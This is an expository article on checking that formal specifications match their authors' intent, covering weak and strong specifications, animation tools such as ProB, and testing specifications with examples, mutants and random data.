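# Checking that a formal specification says what its authors mean

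## What a proof leaves unchecked

A formal specification states, in a formal language, what a program, theorem or other system must satisfy. Engineers and mathematicians write specifications so that a machine can check the system against them. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof that the program meets its specification covers every input.

*Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines formal specifications as "mathematically precise descriptions of the behavior or properties of a system". It also says that the participants could not agree on what a specification is. Some had in mind a description of expected behaviour, while others would have counted almost any software artifact, including code. Proof requires a specification in the strict, mathematical sense, because a machine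 needs a statement with one exact meaning.

A specification is meant to capture what its authors or users want, which exists only in their heads and in ordinary language. Verification is checking that a system satisfies its specification, while validation is checking that the specification matches that intent. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides that draws on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, reduces the distinction to two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The questions are clearer than the definitions the slides take from Boehm, in which validation means evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, something many engineers would call verification. Heimdahl's *A Case for Specification Validation* (2008) gives a more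 useful definition, in which validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, so that a system built exactly to them would be safe and effective in use.

Software can meet its requirements and still be wrong, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter shows. *SWE-055*, NASA's handbook entry on validating requirements, traces the accident to a ground software file that supplied trajectory data in English units. The interface documentation called for metric units, but according to the handbook, the requirements called for English ones. Checking the software against those requirements would not have revealed the error.

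### What the machine does check

A specification for a single program usually has two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the program runs, and the postcondition is what the program must guarantee afterwards. A square-root routine might have the precondition that its input is not negative and the postcondition that its result squared equals the input. If the input is negative, any behavior satisfies the specification.

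A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that checks every step of a formal proof. A person or an AI system supplies the proof, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels for the same language, so one may reveal a fault in another. This precaution is sensible because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in Lean, since patched, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked.

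A model checker instead explores every state that a finite model of a system can reach. It either confirms that a stated property holds or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the property.

Even if all these tools work perfectly, they provide only verification. *SpecAgent* (2026), which describes AI agents that write specifications for existing programs, states that a successful run "only establishes the consistency between the program and specifications".

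### Sorting a list

An obvious specification for a program that should sort a list of numbers is that, for every input, the output is in increasing order, with equal neighbours allowed. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because the empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof that this program meets the specification, and the proof would have no gap.

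The author might then require the output to contain the same items as the input. That rules out a program that always returns the empty list, but still allows one that sorts the list and drops repeats. The clause must require the same items *the same number of times*, which makes the output a permutation of the input. *Week 9*, a chapter of a programming course in Lean, states the whole specification in two clauses: for every list, the program's output is sorted and is a permutation of that list. Course material at Pomona College gives the same two clauses in Rocq.

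Here is how four programs fare when the input is [3, 1, 3]:

| Program | Output | "In order" | "In order, same items" | "In order, same items the same number of times" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | [] | admitted | rejected | rejected |
| Sorts and drops repeats | [1, 3] | admitted | admitted | rejected |
| Returns its input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | rejected | rejected | rejected |
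| Sorts | [1, 3, 3] | admitted | admitted | admitted |

The ordering clause is just as necessary. Without it, a program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the specification, since every list is a permutation of itself.

For plain numbers, the full specification allows only one output, because a given collection of numbers has only one arrangement in increasing order. But when records are sorted by date, two with the same date may come out in either order, even if the user wanted ties kept in their original order. The specification also sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds a sorted one satisfies both clauses, but would be too slow to use on a list of fifty items.

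A specification can also be too strict. If the ordering clause required each item to be strictly smaller than the next, no output would be valid for [3, 1, 3], so no program could satisfy the specification. This mistake shows up when somebody tries to prove a good sorting program correct and the proof fails. The empty-list mistake causes no such failure. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI-written specifications in the Rust verifier Verus, calls weak postconditions "particularly dangerous" because they can allow wrong code to pass formal verification.

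### Too weak and too strong

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, make the comparison exact by treating both sides as sets. Let *I* be the set of all input-output pairs that the user intends, and *S* the set of all pairs that the specification admits. The specification matches the intent when *S* = *I*, and that equality splits into two inclusions:

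- *S* ⊆ *I*: every pair that the specification admits is one the user wants.
- *I* ⊆ *S*: every pair that the user wants is one the specification admits.

If *S* ⊆ *I* fails, the specification allows some unwanted pair and is too weak. For example, the ordering clause alone allows input [3, 1, 3] with output []. If *I* ⊆ *S* fails, the specification forbids some wanted pair and is too strong. Both inclusions can fail together. For a system that runs continuously, such as a flight controller, *S* and *I* contain whole histories of behaviour instead of pairs, and the same inclusions apply.

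Dai and colleagues work through a small programming exercise in these terms. The program must find the last position in a list, counting from 0, where an item is smaller than the one before it (a drop), and return −1 if there is none. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the right answer is 1, since 0 is smaller than 6. One AI-written formula is too weak because it allows every right answer but also allows −1 when a drop exists. A buggy program that searches backwards, stops one position early and returns −1 for this list would satisfy it. Another formula requires the answer to be the last position with a drop, even when the list has no drop. This is too strong, since it rejects the correct answer, −1, for a list such as [1, 2, 3].

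*SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training AI models to write specifications, counts a pair (*x*, *y*) as admitted when the implication Pre(*x*) ⇒ Post(*x*, *y*) is true. An implication with a false condition is always true, so when an input violates the precondition, the specification admits *every* output for that input. A precondition that is too strong therefore makes the specification as a whole too weak. The paper's example is a specification for finding the maximum of an array. Its postcondition accepts any sufficiently large number, and its precondition excludes empty arrays, which the program handles. *SpecRL* labels the postcondition "too weak" and the precondition "too strong", but both faults enlarge *S*. A precondition that is too weak can likewise make the specification too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* describes an AI-written precondition that omitted the one input property that the output's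 correctness depends on. No proof was possible, because the program had to give right answers on inputs it was never meant to receive.

Many authors grade specifications as "sound" and "complete", but they use the words in opposite senses. For Dai and colleagues, a sound specification admits nothing unwanted and a complete one admits everything wanted. *VerusEval* (2026), *AuXSpec* (2026) and *Verus-SpecGym* use the same definitions. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reverses the terms: a sound specification rejects no valid program, and a complete one rejects the invalid ones. *SpecRL* uses Lahiri's definitions. Dai and colleagues and Lahiri each describe an example as sound but incomplete, but the first example is too strong and the second is too weak. A reported rate of "sound" specifications is therefore meaningless until someone restates it as a rate of specifications that are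 not too weak, or not too strong.

Papers also differ in what they compare a specification against. *SpecRL* compares it with the program it describes, and acknowledges that this does not recover any intent missing from the code. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug perfectly gets the highest score. *VerusEval* sometimes uses a reference specification, which it assumes to be faithful. That comparison exposed one contract that permits the output [9] for an input made of the lists [1, 2] and [3], even though the verifier had accepted the code with that contract.

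### How specifications go wrong

The commonly reported faults fall into six types:

- Too weak: an AI-written specification for finding the elements common to two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to occur twice. As Lahiri points out, the empty list always satisfies it.
- Too strong: in one case from *Verus-SpecGym*, an AI model described the permitted outputs in such a complicated way that the description ruled out correct solutions.
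- Vacuous, meaning true for a reason that has nothing to do with the intended content: "every list with fewer than zero items comes out sorted" holds of any program whatever.
- Wrong property: a user asks a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and wants [1, 3, 4], with the 2 gone entirely, but the specification demands [1, 2, 3, 4]. The example is Lahiri's.
- Wrong definition underneath: a flight-control rule began with a named condition, roughly "when the pilot selects a lateral mode by hand". Heimdahl warns that if the definition behind such a name can never come true, the rule reads well and its proof succeeds, but the proof is worthless.
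- False assumption about the environment: the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the runtime on which a verified compression program depended, and which the proof took to be correct.

These types of fault overlap. The "remove duplicates" specification is both too weak and too strong, since it admits an unwanted answer and rejects the wanted one. Vacuity is the extreme case of weakness. A wrong definition can cause any of the other faults, but it deserves separate mention because a reviewer who reads only the top line of the specification will miss it.

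Assumptions about the environment are a different kind of problem, because the system can fail even when *S* and *I* agree perfectly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the rest of the machine. In more than eight months, the researchers found none in the verified protocols themselves, which is a good result for verification.

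### Why no algorithm can settle the match

A machine can often prove that two formal specifications are equivalent or find a case where they differ. But validation requires checking that *S* equals *I*, and only the user knows *I*. Dai and colleagues conclude that this check cannot be automated. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and calls the limit "a property of the problem" rather than a design choice, because the only other evidence of what the user wants is a description in ordinary language, which has no formal meaning to compare *S* with.

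More computing power does not settle whether a specification says what somebody meant. A stronger AI system may guess better at what the person meant, but the person still has to confirm the guess. Writing the intent down formally does not help either, because the result is another specification that has to be checked against what the person meant.

A machine can answer some useful questions about *S* alone. *SpecAgent* uses a verifier to try to prove that two calls of the same function on the same input must return the same value. If the proof succeeds, the specification completely determines the output. But a specification requiring the output to always be the empty list would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a specification is right. And if a task has several acceptable answers, even a good specification will fail the check.

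People can judge particular pairs of inputs and outputs. If a user rejects even one pair that the specification allows, the specification is too weak. Approval is much less conclusive, because a user who approves a hundred pairs has checked only those, and a specification for sorting covers infinitely many.

Users often have no particular reading of an ambiguous description in mind. Dai and colleagues assume that they do, and that every informal description therefore has a definite set *I* behind it. Heimdahl describes a project on an aircraft's flight guidance system in which engineers turned informal requirements into more than 300 formal properties and ran a model checker on them. One requirement, which everybody regarded as settled, was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode if that mode is not already selected. The model checker found two ways for this to fail. A more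 urgent event could arrive at the same moment and take precedence, or the switch could belong to the side of the duplicated system that was inactive at the time. Both behaviours were correct, and nobody had realised that the requirement was too strong. By the end the team had revised virtually all of its original English requirements.

So part of the intent formed only while the engineers were trying to write it down. When several people have a stake, there may not be a single intent to find. According to NASA, a common problem in validation is getting stakeholders with different views to agree on one version of a requirement.

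### Why the question has grown

The engineers who built the actual flight guidance system had handled both exceptions correctly, though no specification mentioned them. They could do this because they knew aircraft. Heimdahl uses the term "collateral validation" for the way experienced people who design, code and test a system also notice when its requirements make no sense. Heimdahl worried that tools which generate code directly from a specification would remove those people, and with them the last chance to catch such errors.

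In 2008 such tools served a few specialised industries. AI systems now write code from a sentence or two of English, and many users accept the result unread. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI has widened it by producing code faster than anyone can review it, and because the code looks right even when it is wrong, which makes its errors harder to spot than a human programmer's. Lahiri proposes having AI translate the user's intent into formal specifications and checking the code against those. Lahiri acknowledges that the specifications themselves need validating and that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

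Dai and colleagues object that a machine-written specification "only relocates the trust problem". That is true, but relocating it can help a good deal, depending on how small and readable the specification is. The sorting specification has two clauses. It is shorter and easier to judge than most sorting programs, and it stays the same whichever program an AI system produces. Specifications for real systems may be neither small nor readable. The formal model in the flight guidance project ran to about 160 pages. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Pamela Zave, who builds formal models of computer networks, reported that 62 percent of the code in one of them served only to validate the rest.

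Proofs have become easier to produce. According to Lean's slides, a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean on its own, passed the existing test suite and proved the code correct. The theorem on the slides is that compressing any data and then decompressing them returns the original, provided the data fit within a chosen size limit. This is worth proving, but it is also true of a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave their data unchanged. The tests presumably rule that out here, but the theorem does not. Mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2026 Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read the proof, so its value depends on whether the statement it proves is the intended one.

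AI systems also write the specifications, and they get them wrong often enough that researchers have built benchmarks to measure it. The seminar participants whom Chechik and colleagues report on were particularly concerned about one model writing both the code and its specification. If the model misreads the request, it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof will then succeed even though the program doesn't do what the user wanted. The participants wanted several different models to check one another's work, with people choosing among the candidates. They conceded that the field can offer those people little help so far, because "little is understood" about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one against a user's intent.

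## Running and animating a specification

Running a specification and watching what it allows is attractive because users can judge examples even if they cannot read logic. But most specifications are not programs. The sorting specification, for instance, contains no instructions for producing a sorted list. The newsletter post *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* describes a specification as a set of possible implementations and code as one member of that set. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) shows that a program can be specified without knowing how to write it. Its example uses TLA+, a language for specifying systems, to specify a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

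A computer can run such a description by searching. Given the input [3, 1, 3], it can try rearrangements until it finds one that is in order. For a system that changes over time, it can search for possible next states, and a person can step through them and judge each one, which engineers call animation.

### Stepping through a model with ProB

Michael Leuschel's group in Düsseldorf develops ProB, an animator and model checker mainly for the specification language B and its relative Event-B. A B model has variables, a rule for their starting values and a list of operations. Each operation has a condition for when it may happen and an effect on the variables. The model also has an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state.

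Before ProB can animate a specification, it must find values for the constants and a starting state. *Tutorial Setup Phases* shows this for a model of a jukebox. ProB first fixes the sizes of whatever the author left open, here limiting integers to the range −1 to 3 and giving the jukebox two tracks. It then looks for constants that satisfy the stated conditions, and finds three possible values for one named "limit". After the user picks one, ProB solves for the starting state, which has zero credit and no tracks selected.

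From then on the user and the tool take turns. In ProB's *Tutorial First Step* the model is a lift that starts on floor 4. The tool lists the two possible operations, up and down. When the user double-clicks "down", the tool computes the new state, floor 3, and lists the operations possible next. A history pane records the steps, a back button undoes them, and a green "OK" shows that the invariant holds.

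### An airlock with a missing condition

Suppose an engineer models a space station's airlock with three variables: the inner door, the outer door and the air pressure in the chamber, which is either 100 or 0 kilopascals. The invariant is that at least one door is closed. At the start, both doors are closed and the pressure is 100. Either door may open if both are closed, and an open door may close. While both doors are closed, a pump may lower the pressure to 0 or a valve may raise it back to 100.

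The engineer now animates an astronaut going out:

| Inner door | Outer door | Pressure | Operations listed | Engineer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 100 | open inner, open outer, pump out | open inner |
| open | closed | 100 | close inner | close inner |
| closed | closed | 100 | open inner, open outer, pump out | open outer |
| closed | open | 100 | close outer | (stops) |

In the last state, the outer door is open to space while the chamber is full of air. The invariant still holds, so the green "OK" stays on. A model checker would not have caught this, because the invariant is true in all six reachable states. Nobody had written down that the outer door may open only at pressure 0 and the inner door only at 100. Adding both conditions to the model leaves four reachable states.

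"Open outer" was on the list from the first row, so an attentive engineer could have objected before choosing any operation. Listing an operation that should be impossible suggests that the specification is too weak, while omitting one that is wanted suggests that it is too strong. If the engineer had carelessly repaired the model by requiring pressure 100 for the outer door, the only operation listed after pumping out would be refilling the chamber.

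After seeing the bad run, the engineer can add a line to the invariant requiring the pressure to be 0 when the outer door is open. A model checker can test that in every reachable state, now and after later changes. Animation was useful here because it led the engineer to state a missing property.

### Alloy and TLC

Alloy, another specification language, comes with a tool that generates examples from constraints. The user describes some kinds of object and the relations between them, and sets a maximum size, perhaps three objects of each kind. A solver then finds an example within that limit that satisfies every constraint, and the tool draws it. The user can then ask for another. Given only the airlock's variables and its original invariant, Alloy could draw the outer door open at pressure 100 without anyone choosing steps that lead there. But the user has little control over which examples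 come first.

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, can explore a model exhaustively or generate random runs through it. Engineers can see an example of a behaviour by having TLC check that the behaviour never happens. If they claim that the outer door never opens, TLC returns a run in which it does.

*IVOIRE* (Stock, Vu and colleagues, 2022), a report from a research project in Linz and Düsseldorf, surveyed the tools for nine specification languages. According to a later version, *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022), step-by-step animation was available for B and TLA+, but the researchers found no evidence of it for Alloy, where users seemed to have to write each scenario by hand.

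### The dispute over executable specifications

Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to what a computer can execute. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarizes their case before answering it. In his summary, Hayes and Jones argue that an executable language can express less and makes authors supply algorithmic detail, which implementers may copy even where another method would be better. An executable specification may also produce only one of several acceptable results, which makes it too strong. They also held that proving a general property is much more powerful than running test cases, and that a program is easier to verify against an abstract statement than against what amounts to another program.

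Fuchs rewrote Hayes and Jones's examples in a logic language, in which the author states a relation and the computer searches for values that satisfy it. The sorting specification keeps its two clauses, and the computer runs it by generating permutations and keeping those that are in order. Given the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a), it returns both acceptable orders, so making the specification executable has not made it too strong. The whole-number square root of *I* is the number *R* for which *R*² ≤ *I* < (*R* + 1)². For *I* = 10, the computer rejects 1 and 2 and accepts 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

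Other examples would run forever without a limit on the search. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a common divisor such that no natural number is a larger common divisor, and checking every natural number would never end. Fuchs capped the search at the first of the two numbers, because no divisor of a number exceeds it. Hayes and Jones doubted that authors could always find such a limit. Fuchs granted this and suggested making an educated guess.

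The Hamming numbers, which have no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5, form an infinite sequence, so Fuchs computes them up to a chosen limit. The printed result for a limit of 20 begins 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8. It omits 1, which satisfies the original definition because it has no prime factors, so the translation changed the meaning. This supports the worry about rewriting specifications to make them run, although running the translation revealed the change.

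Fuchs left one example untranslated, a definition of an approximate square root of *x* as any number within 0.01 of a real number *r* with *r*² = *x*. Fuchs objected that this gives no indication of how to calculate the root, and concluded that specifications ought to be constructive, meaning that they show how to find the thing they describe. But that restricts what authors may write, which Hayes and Jones had warned against. Neither side seems to have noticed another problem, which is that the formula, as Fuchs prints it, also accepts −2 as the square root of 4.

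The two sides disagreed less about testing than the titles of their papers suggest. Fuchs agreed that a finite number of runs cannot predict general behaviour, but replied that running a specification still gives users something to react to before anyone has built the system. This matters most for things like user interfaces, which reasoning alone cannot settle. When a question has finitely many solutions, a logic language can also list them all, which proves there are no others.

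### What solvers changed

A constraint solver uses the conditions themselves to narrow down the possible values instead of trying each one. This made it practical to run many specifications written without execution in mind. *Agile Specifications* (2009) describes Hayes and Jones as having argued that executing such specifications was infeasible, and suggests that twenty years of advances may have made it possible. Their main argument, though, was about what authors lose when the language is restricted to make specifications executable, and with solvers they lose less. An author can now write freely and let the tool run as much as it can. Solvers for real-number arithmetic, such as Microsoft's Z3, can find answers to the square-root formula directly, including −2. ProB gained a new translation to Z3 in 2021.

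Unbounded quantifiers remain a problem. An animator can find a pair of twin primes above 10 (11 and 13), but it cannot confirm by searching that there is such a pair above *every* number. Unless ProB can infer limits from the model, it tries integers only within a preset range. ProB's *Tutorial Understanding the Complexity of B Animation* acknowledges that with unbounded integers the tool can therefore miss solutions and sometimes give wrong answers. When the search has no natural end, ProB registers a warning and may return "unknown".

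ProB has only partial support for infinite sets. For years it had to assign a finite size to every set that the author left unspecified. Since version 1.12, released in April 2023, it has also allowed these sets to be infinite if the model states that they are. It can represent some other infinite sets by a formula instead of a list of members. Finite sizes can hide faults. For example, a fault that needs three tracks never shows up in a jukebox with two.

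Some finite problems are also too large to solve in practice. ProB's *Tips* gives the example of a model that defines an operation on relations as an unknown function, which the tool must find. On a set of three elements there are 2⁹ = 512 relations, so there are 512⁵¹² functions from relations to relations, about 1.4 × 10¹³⁸⁷. *Tips* recommends defining the operation differently.

### Recording what people have approved

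An animation session shows little about later versions of the model. B and Event-B projects usually begin with a simple model and add detail in steps. At each step, engineers must prove formulas called proof obligations to show that the new version keeps the old properties. In *Validation Obligations*, Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021) proposed a counterpart for validation. Engineers attach to each requirement one or more tasks that check it, such as replaying a recorded scenario, model-checking a property or having an expert inspect a picture. They repeat these tasks whenever the model changes.

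A recorded scenario is a list of steps, each with an optional condition that must hold after it. Stock and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian crossing with one light for cars and one for pedestrians. The model checker checks a safety requirement, that at least one light is always red, as an invariant. Two scenarios cover a full cycle of each light. Together they cover all six of the model's states, including the one before it starts, and all seven transitions. Covering every transition is hardly ever possible with a real system.

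Traffic lights stuck on red forever would satisfy the safety requirement. *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* guards against this by using the model checker to check that the cars' light never leaves red, and counts the task as passed only if that check fails.

Replaying wanted scenarios catches changes that make a model too strong, because some step will no longer be possible, but it misses changes that make the model too weak, since a model that allowed everything would replay every scenario. To express unwanted scenarios, the formal notation has a "not" that turns a task's failure into success. The airlock engineer could store the proper exit as a run that must replay and the decompression accident as a run that must not.

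When a task fails, the engineers still have to work out whether the fault lies in the task, the requirement or the model. Adding detail to the model can also break a recorded run for trivial reasons, such as extra steps between the old ones. *Trace Refinement in B and Event-B* (2022) presents a tool that automatically adapts recorded runs to the more detailed model, so that engineers can check whether it still allows the approved behaviour. Vu's *Validation Obligations in Practice* lists uses on aircraft landing gear, car lights, an aviation arrival manager, and AI for railway shunting and highway driving. The landing-gear model was older than the method, so the engineers added the obligations afterwards.

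### What animation has found in industry

Mashkoor and colleagues report that modellers found around 40 issues in a requirements document while formalising the principles for a new level of the European Train Control System. The document's owners issued corrected versions. Animations of the model helped railway experts understand and correct the issues. In a second project, on adaptive car headlights, the team animated and model-checked the specification before attempting any proofs, and again found errors in the requirements. Mashkoor and colleagues do not report how many of the issues came from animation and how many from writing the model, and nobody measured what careful reading would have found.

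*The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements* (McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues, 1996) describes a project that used several methods to check a specification of more than 1,000 axioms for predicting conflicts between aircraft over the North Atlantic. A typical axiom sets the vertical separation at 4,000 feet if at least one aircraft is supersonic and both are above 43,000 feet. The team translated the axioms into the logic language Prolog and ran them on test cases. They also built a simulator in which air traffic controllers could enter two flight paths, see whether they conflicted under the specification and ask why. Controllers also read parts of the specification in structured English, while the team checked the specification's grammar by machine and reasoned about its consistency.

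All five activities found errors. According to McCluskey and colleagues, running the specification was easy to repeat after every change, but a wrong answer depended on so many axioms that it often didn't show which one was faulty. Reading the axioms located faults directly, but reading all of them was not feasible. The two methods complement each other, at least for a specification like this one, which describes a fixed set of flight paths and has no changing state.

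People who use animation must also trust the tool that performs it. Heimdahl points out that if the tool misrepresents the meaning of the specification language, all the validation done with it is invalid. A similar problem arose after Siemens began using ProB in 2009 to check data, in place of its own proof procedures. *Who watches the watchers* (2014) describes how ProB's developers then had to document and validate the tool itself under the European standard for railway software.

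### Animation compared with reading

Li (2015), in *A Systematic Inspection Approach to Verifying and Validating Formal Specifications*, ran a controlled comparison of reading with an ordinary checklist and reading that follows an animation. Fifty-five students had two hours to find bugs in a formal specification for banking and securities trading. Li had inserted 70 bugs, and the students found another 13. Experienced students with the checklist found an average of 22.8 of the 83 bugs. Equally experienced students who read the specification in the order an animation would visit its parts, with specific questions for each part, found 34.9. A less experienced group with the same guidance found 16.6.

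The guided method clearly helped, but the result is weaker evidence for animation than it looks, because the students worked on paper and ran nothing. They also had better questions than the comparison group, so the reading order may have contributed little. Software can catch many of the bugs, such as variables of the wrong type. Eighteen of the bugs concerned what an operation does, which is closest to validation. Li's individual results work out at 3.6 of these found with the ordinary checklist and 5.7 with guidance. One of the 18 was a withdrawal that added the money to the account. Some guided students missed it, but an animator would have exposed it the first time someone ran a withdrawal.

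### Runs that nobody tries

An animator exposes a fault only if someone runs it through a scenario in which the fault appears. The engineers on Heimdahl's flight guidance project simulated their model continually while building it, and corrected many unclear requirements as a result. But they found the two exceptions to the heading-switch requirement only when they ran the model checker. Heimdahl thinks significant flaws would probably have remained if the team had only built the executable model and tested it.

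The display can also hide runs. ProB's *Tutorial Animation Tips* gives the lift an operation that jumps to any floor from 0 to 99. By default, ProB lists ten of the hundred possible jumps and shows a small orange button to indicate that there are more.

Automatically generated inputs can produce runs that people would not think of, but someone still has to recognise which runs are wrong, and that depends on knowing the subject. The experienced students in Li's guided group found 60 percent of the bugs in the banking part of the specification but 30 percent in the securities part. Li's explanation is that almost all of these students had a bank account, but few had ever traded shares.

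## Testing a specification with examples, generated data and mutants

If somebody already knows the right output for some inputs, a computer can do part of the judging that animation leaves to people. It can test whether the specification is too strong by checking that the specification accepts each right output. It can then change the outputs and check that the specification rejects the wrong ones, which tests whether the specification is too weak.

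### Acceptance and rejection scores

Let *T* be a set of input-output pairs known to be right. Changing the outputs while keeping the inputs gives a second set, *M*, whose members are called mutants. Each check then produces a score:

- acceptance score = pairs in *T* that the specification admits ÷ all pairs in *T*
- rejection score = pairs in *M* that the specification does not admit ÷ all pairs in *M*

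Suppose a program must return the largest item in a list. Three right pairs are [3, 1, 2] with 3, [5, 5] with 5, and [−4, −2] with −2. Adding or subtracting 1 or 2 from each answer gives twelve mutants. Five possible postconditions score as follows:

| Postcondition | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Any result is allowed | 3/3 | 0/12 |
| The result is at least as large as every item | 3/3 | 6/12 |
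| The same, and the result occurs in the list | 3/3 | 12/12 |
| The same again, and the result is not negative | 2/3 | 12/12 |
| No result is allowed | 0/3 | 12/12 |

Neither score is useful alone, since a postcondition that allows every output scores 1 for acceptance and one that allows no output scores 1 for rejection. The rejection score also depends on the choice of mutants. The second postcondition would have scored 0 if every mutant had raised the answer and 1 if every mutant had lowered it.

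*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which tested specifications against changed outputs, passed a weak specification for picking the odd numbers out of a list. The specification did not require the numbers to keep their order. Mutants that change, drop or add a number cannot expose that fault, because none of them contains the right numbers in the wrong order.

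*SpecRL* makes mutants by having a language model propose wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as answers that are off by one. Other researchers make small changes to a correct program, run the changed program, and keep the outputs that differ from the original's. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) also uses changed programs as mutants, and counts a set of postconditions as complete if it accepts the correct program's behaviour and catches every mutant. The paper describes this test as a proxy for completeness.

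A mutant can also be correct. If the task is to find the elements that two lists share, [5, 4] may be as good an answer as [4, 5], so accepting both should not lower a specification's score.

### Testing with a prover

A specification that can run is easy to evaluate on an input-output pair, but many cannot run because they contain clauses about all numbers or all lists. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses a prover instead. For a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the method replaces the program's body with lines that set the input and output to the test's values. Dafny then tries to prove that the postcondition holds. The proof should succeed for a correct output and fail for a mutated one.

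Lahiri's main example is the specification for shared elements that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" although the empty list always satisfies it. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], Dafny proves that the specification accepts the right answer, [4, 5]. The proof fails for [6], as it should, because 6 is not in both lists. But Dafny also proves that the specification accepts the wrong answers [4] and [5], because no clause requires the result to contain *every* shared element. The specification's rejection score is 0.6. Changing "if a number is in the result, it is in both lists" to "if and only if" repairs the specification.

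Lahiri tried the method on 153 Dafny specifications, some AI-written and some human-written, which other researchers had labelled by hand. The tool could check 64 of them. With a few exceptions, specifications labelled "strong" had rejection scores above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" had scores below it. At least three of the exceptions were weaker than their labels indicated. One was supposed to describe the greatest difference between any two items in a list, but it accepted any number at least that large.

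Three more "strong" specifications failed the acceptance check because their tests were wrong. Somebody had miscopied the tests from an earlier collection, and one, for instance, gave the cube of 5 as 25. A failed acceptance check therefore shows only that the specification and the test's expected answer disagree.

The tool's simple file reader could not handle some of the 89 unchecked specifications, and the prover could not handle others. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the prover has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96. More generally, a proof can fail even when the statement is true. Lahiri's method treats a failed proof as a rejection, on the grounds that Dafny has already proved almost the same statement for the right output. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Spec-Harness*. They ask the prover to show either that the specification admits a pair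 or that the specification excludes it, and they leave out any pair for which the prover can do neither.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prover matters. The researchers wrote Rocq specifications by hand for 164 small programming exercises and had AI models try to prove that each specification accepted all of its tests, about 756 per exercise. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded for only 50 of these human-written specifications. With Gemini as the prover, 46 of the 164 specifications that Gemini wrote passed, and 25 of GPT-5's. Because only 50 of the carefully reviewed human specifications passed, the figures for the AI-written ones are hard to read as error rates.

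Yang and colleagues' rejection check has the opposite bias. For all six models, every specification that accepted all its tests also passed the check against mutants. They attribute this result to their large test suite and the simplicity of the programs. But they counted a mutant as rejected unless a model proved that the specification accepted it, so a weak specification would look good if the model was poor at writing proofs.

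### Testing with random data

Property-based testing checks a general statement on many automatically generated inputs. Programmers normally use it to test a program against a specification they trust. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Feng and Sergey (2026) use it to test the specification itself. They had first tried Lahiri's approach in Lean, where a budget that would be enough for dozens of tests in Dafny was barely enough for three or four.

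Their method starts from an input and its intended output and makes three checks:

- The input satisfies the precondition.
- The intended output satisfies the postcondition.
- No *other* output satisfies the postcondition.

The third check covers infinitely many outputs, so a testing library called Plausible searches for counterexamples. It tries random outputs and slightly altered versions of the intended output, made for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list. One counterexample is enough to flag the specification.

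One of their examples comes from VERINA, a published benchmark of specifications in Lean. The task is to find the last position of a value in a sorted list, counting from 0, and to return −1 if the value is absent. VERINA's human-written postcondition had two parts:

- If the result is 0 or more, the item at that position equals the value, and no later item does.
- If the result is −1, no item equals the value.

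This looks right. But take the empty list and the value 0, for which the only right answer is −1, and try the two neighbouring numbers:

| Result | What the postcondition requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | No item equals 0, which is true of an empty list | admitted |
| 0 | The item at position 0 equals 0. No such item exists, but Lean's lookup returns a default value, which is 0 | admitted |
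| −2 | Nothing, since neither part applies | admitted |

Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list removes both faults. The test revealed both only because it used the value 0, which matches the default. With the value 7, the postcondition would have rejected the result 0 but still accepted −2.

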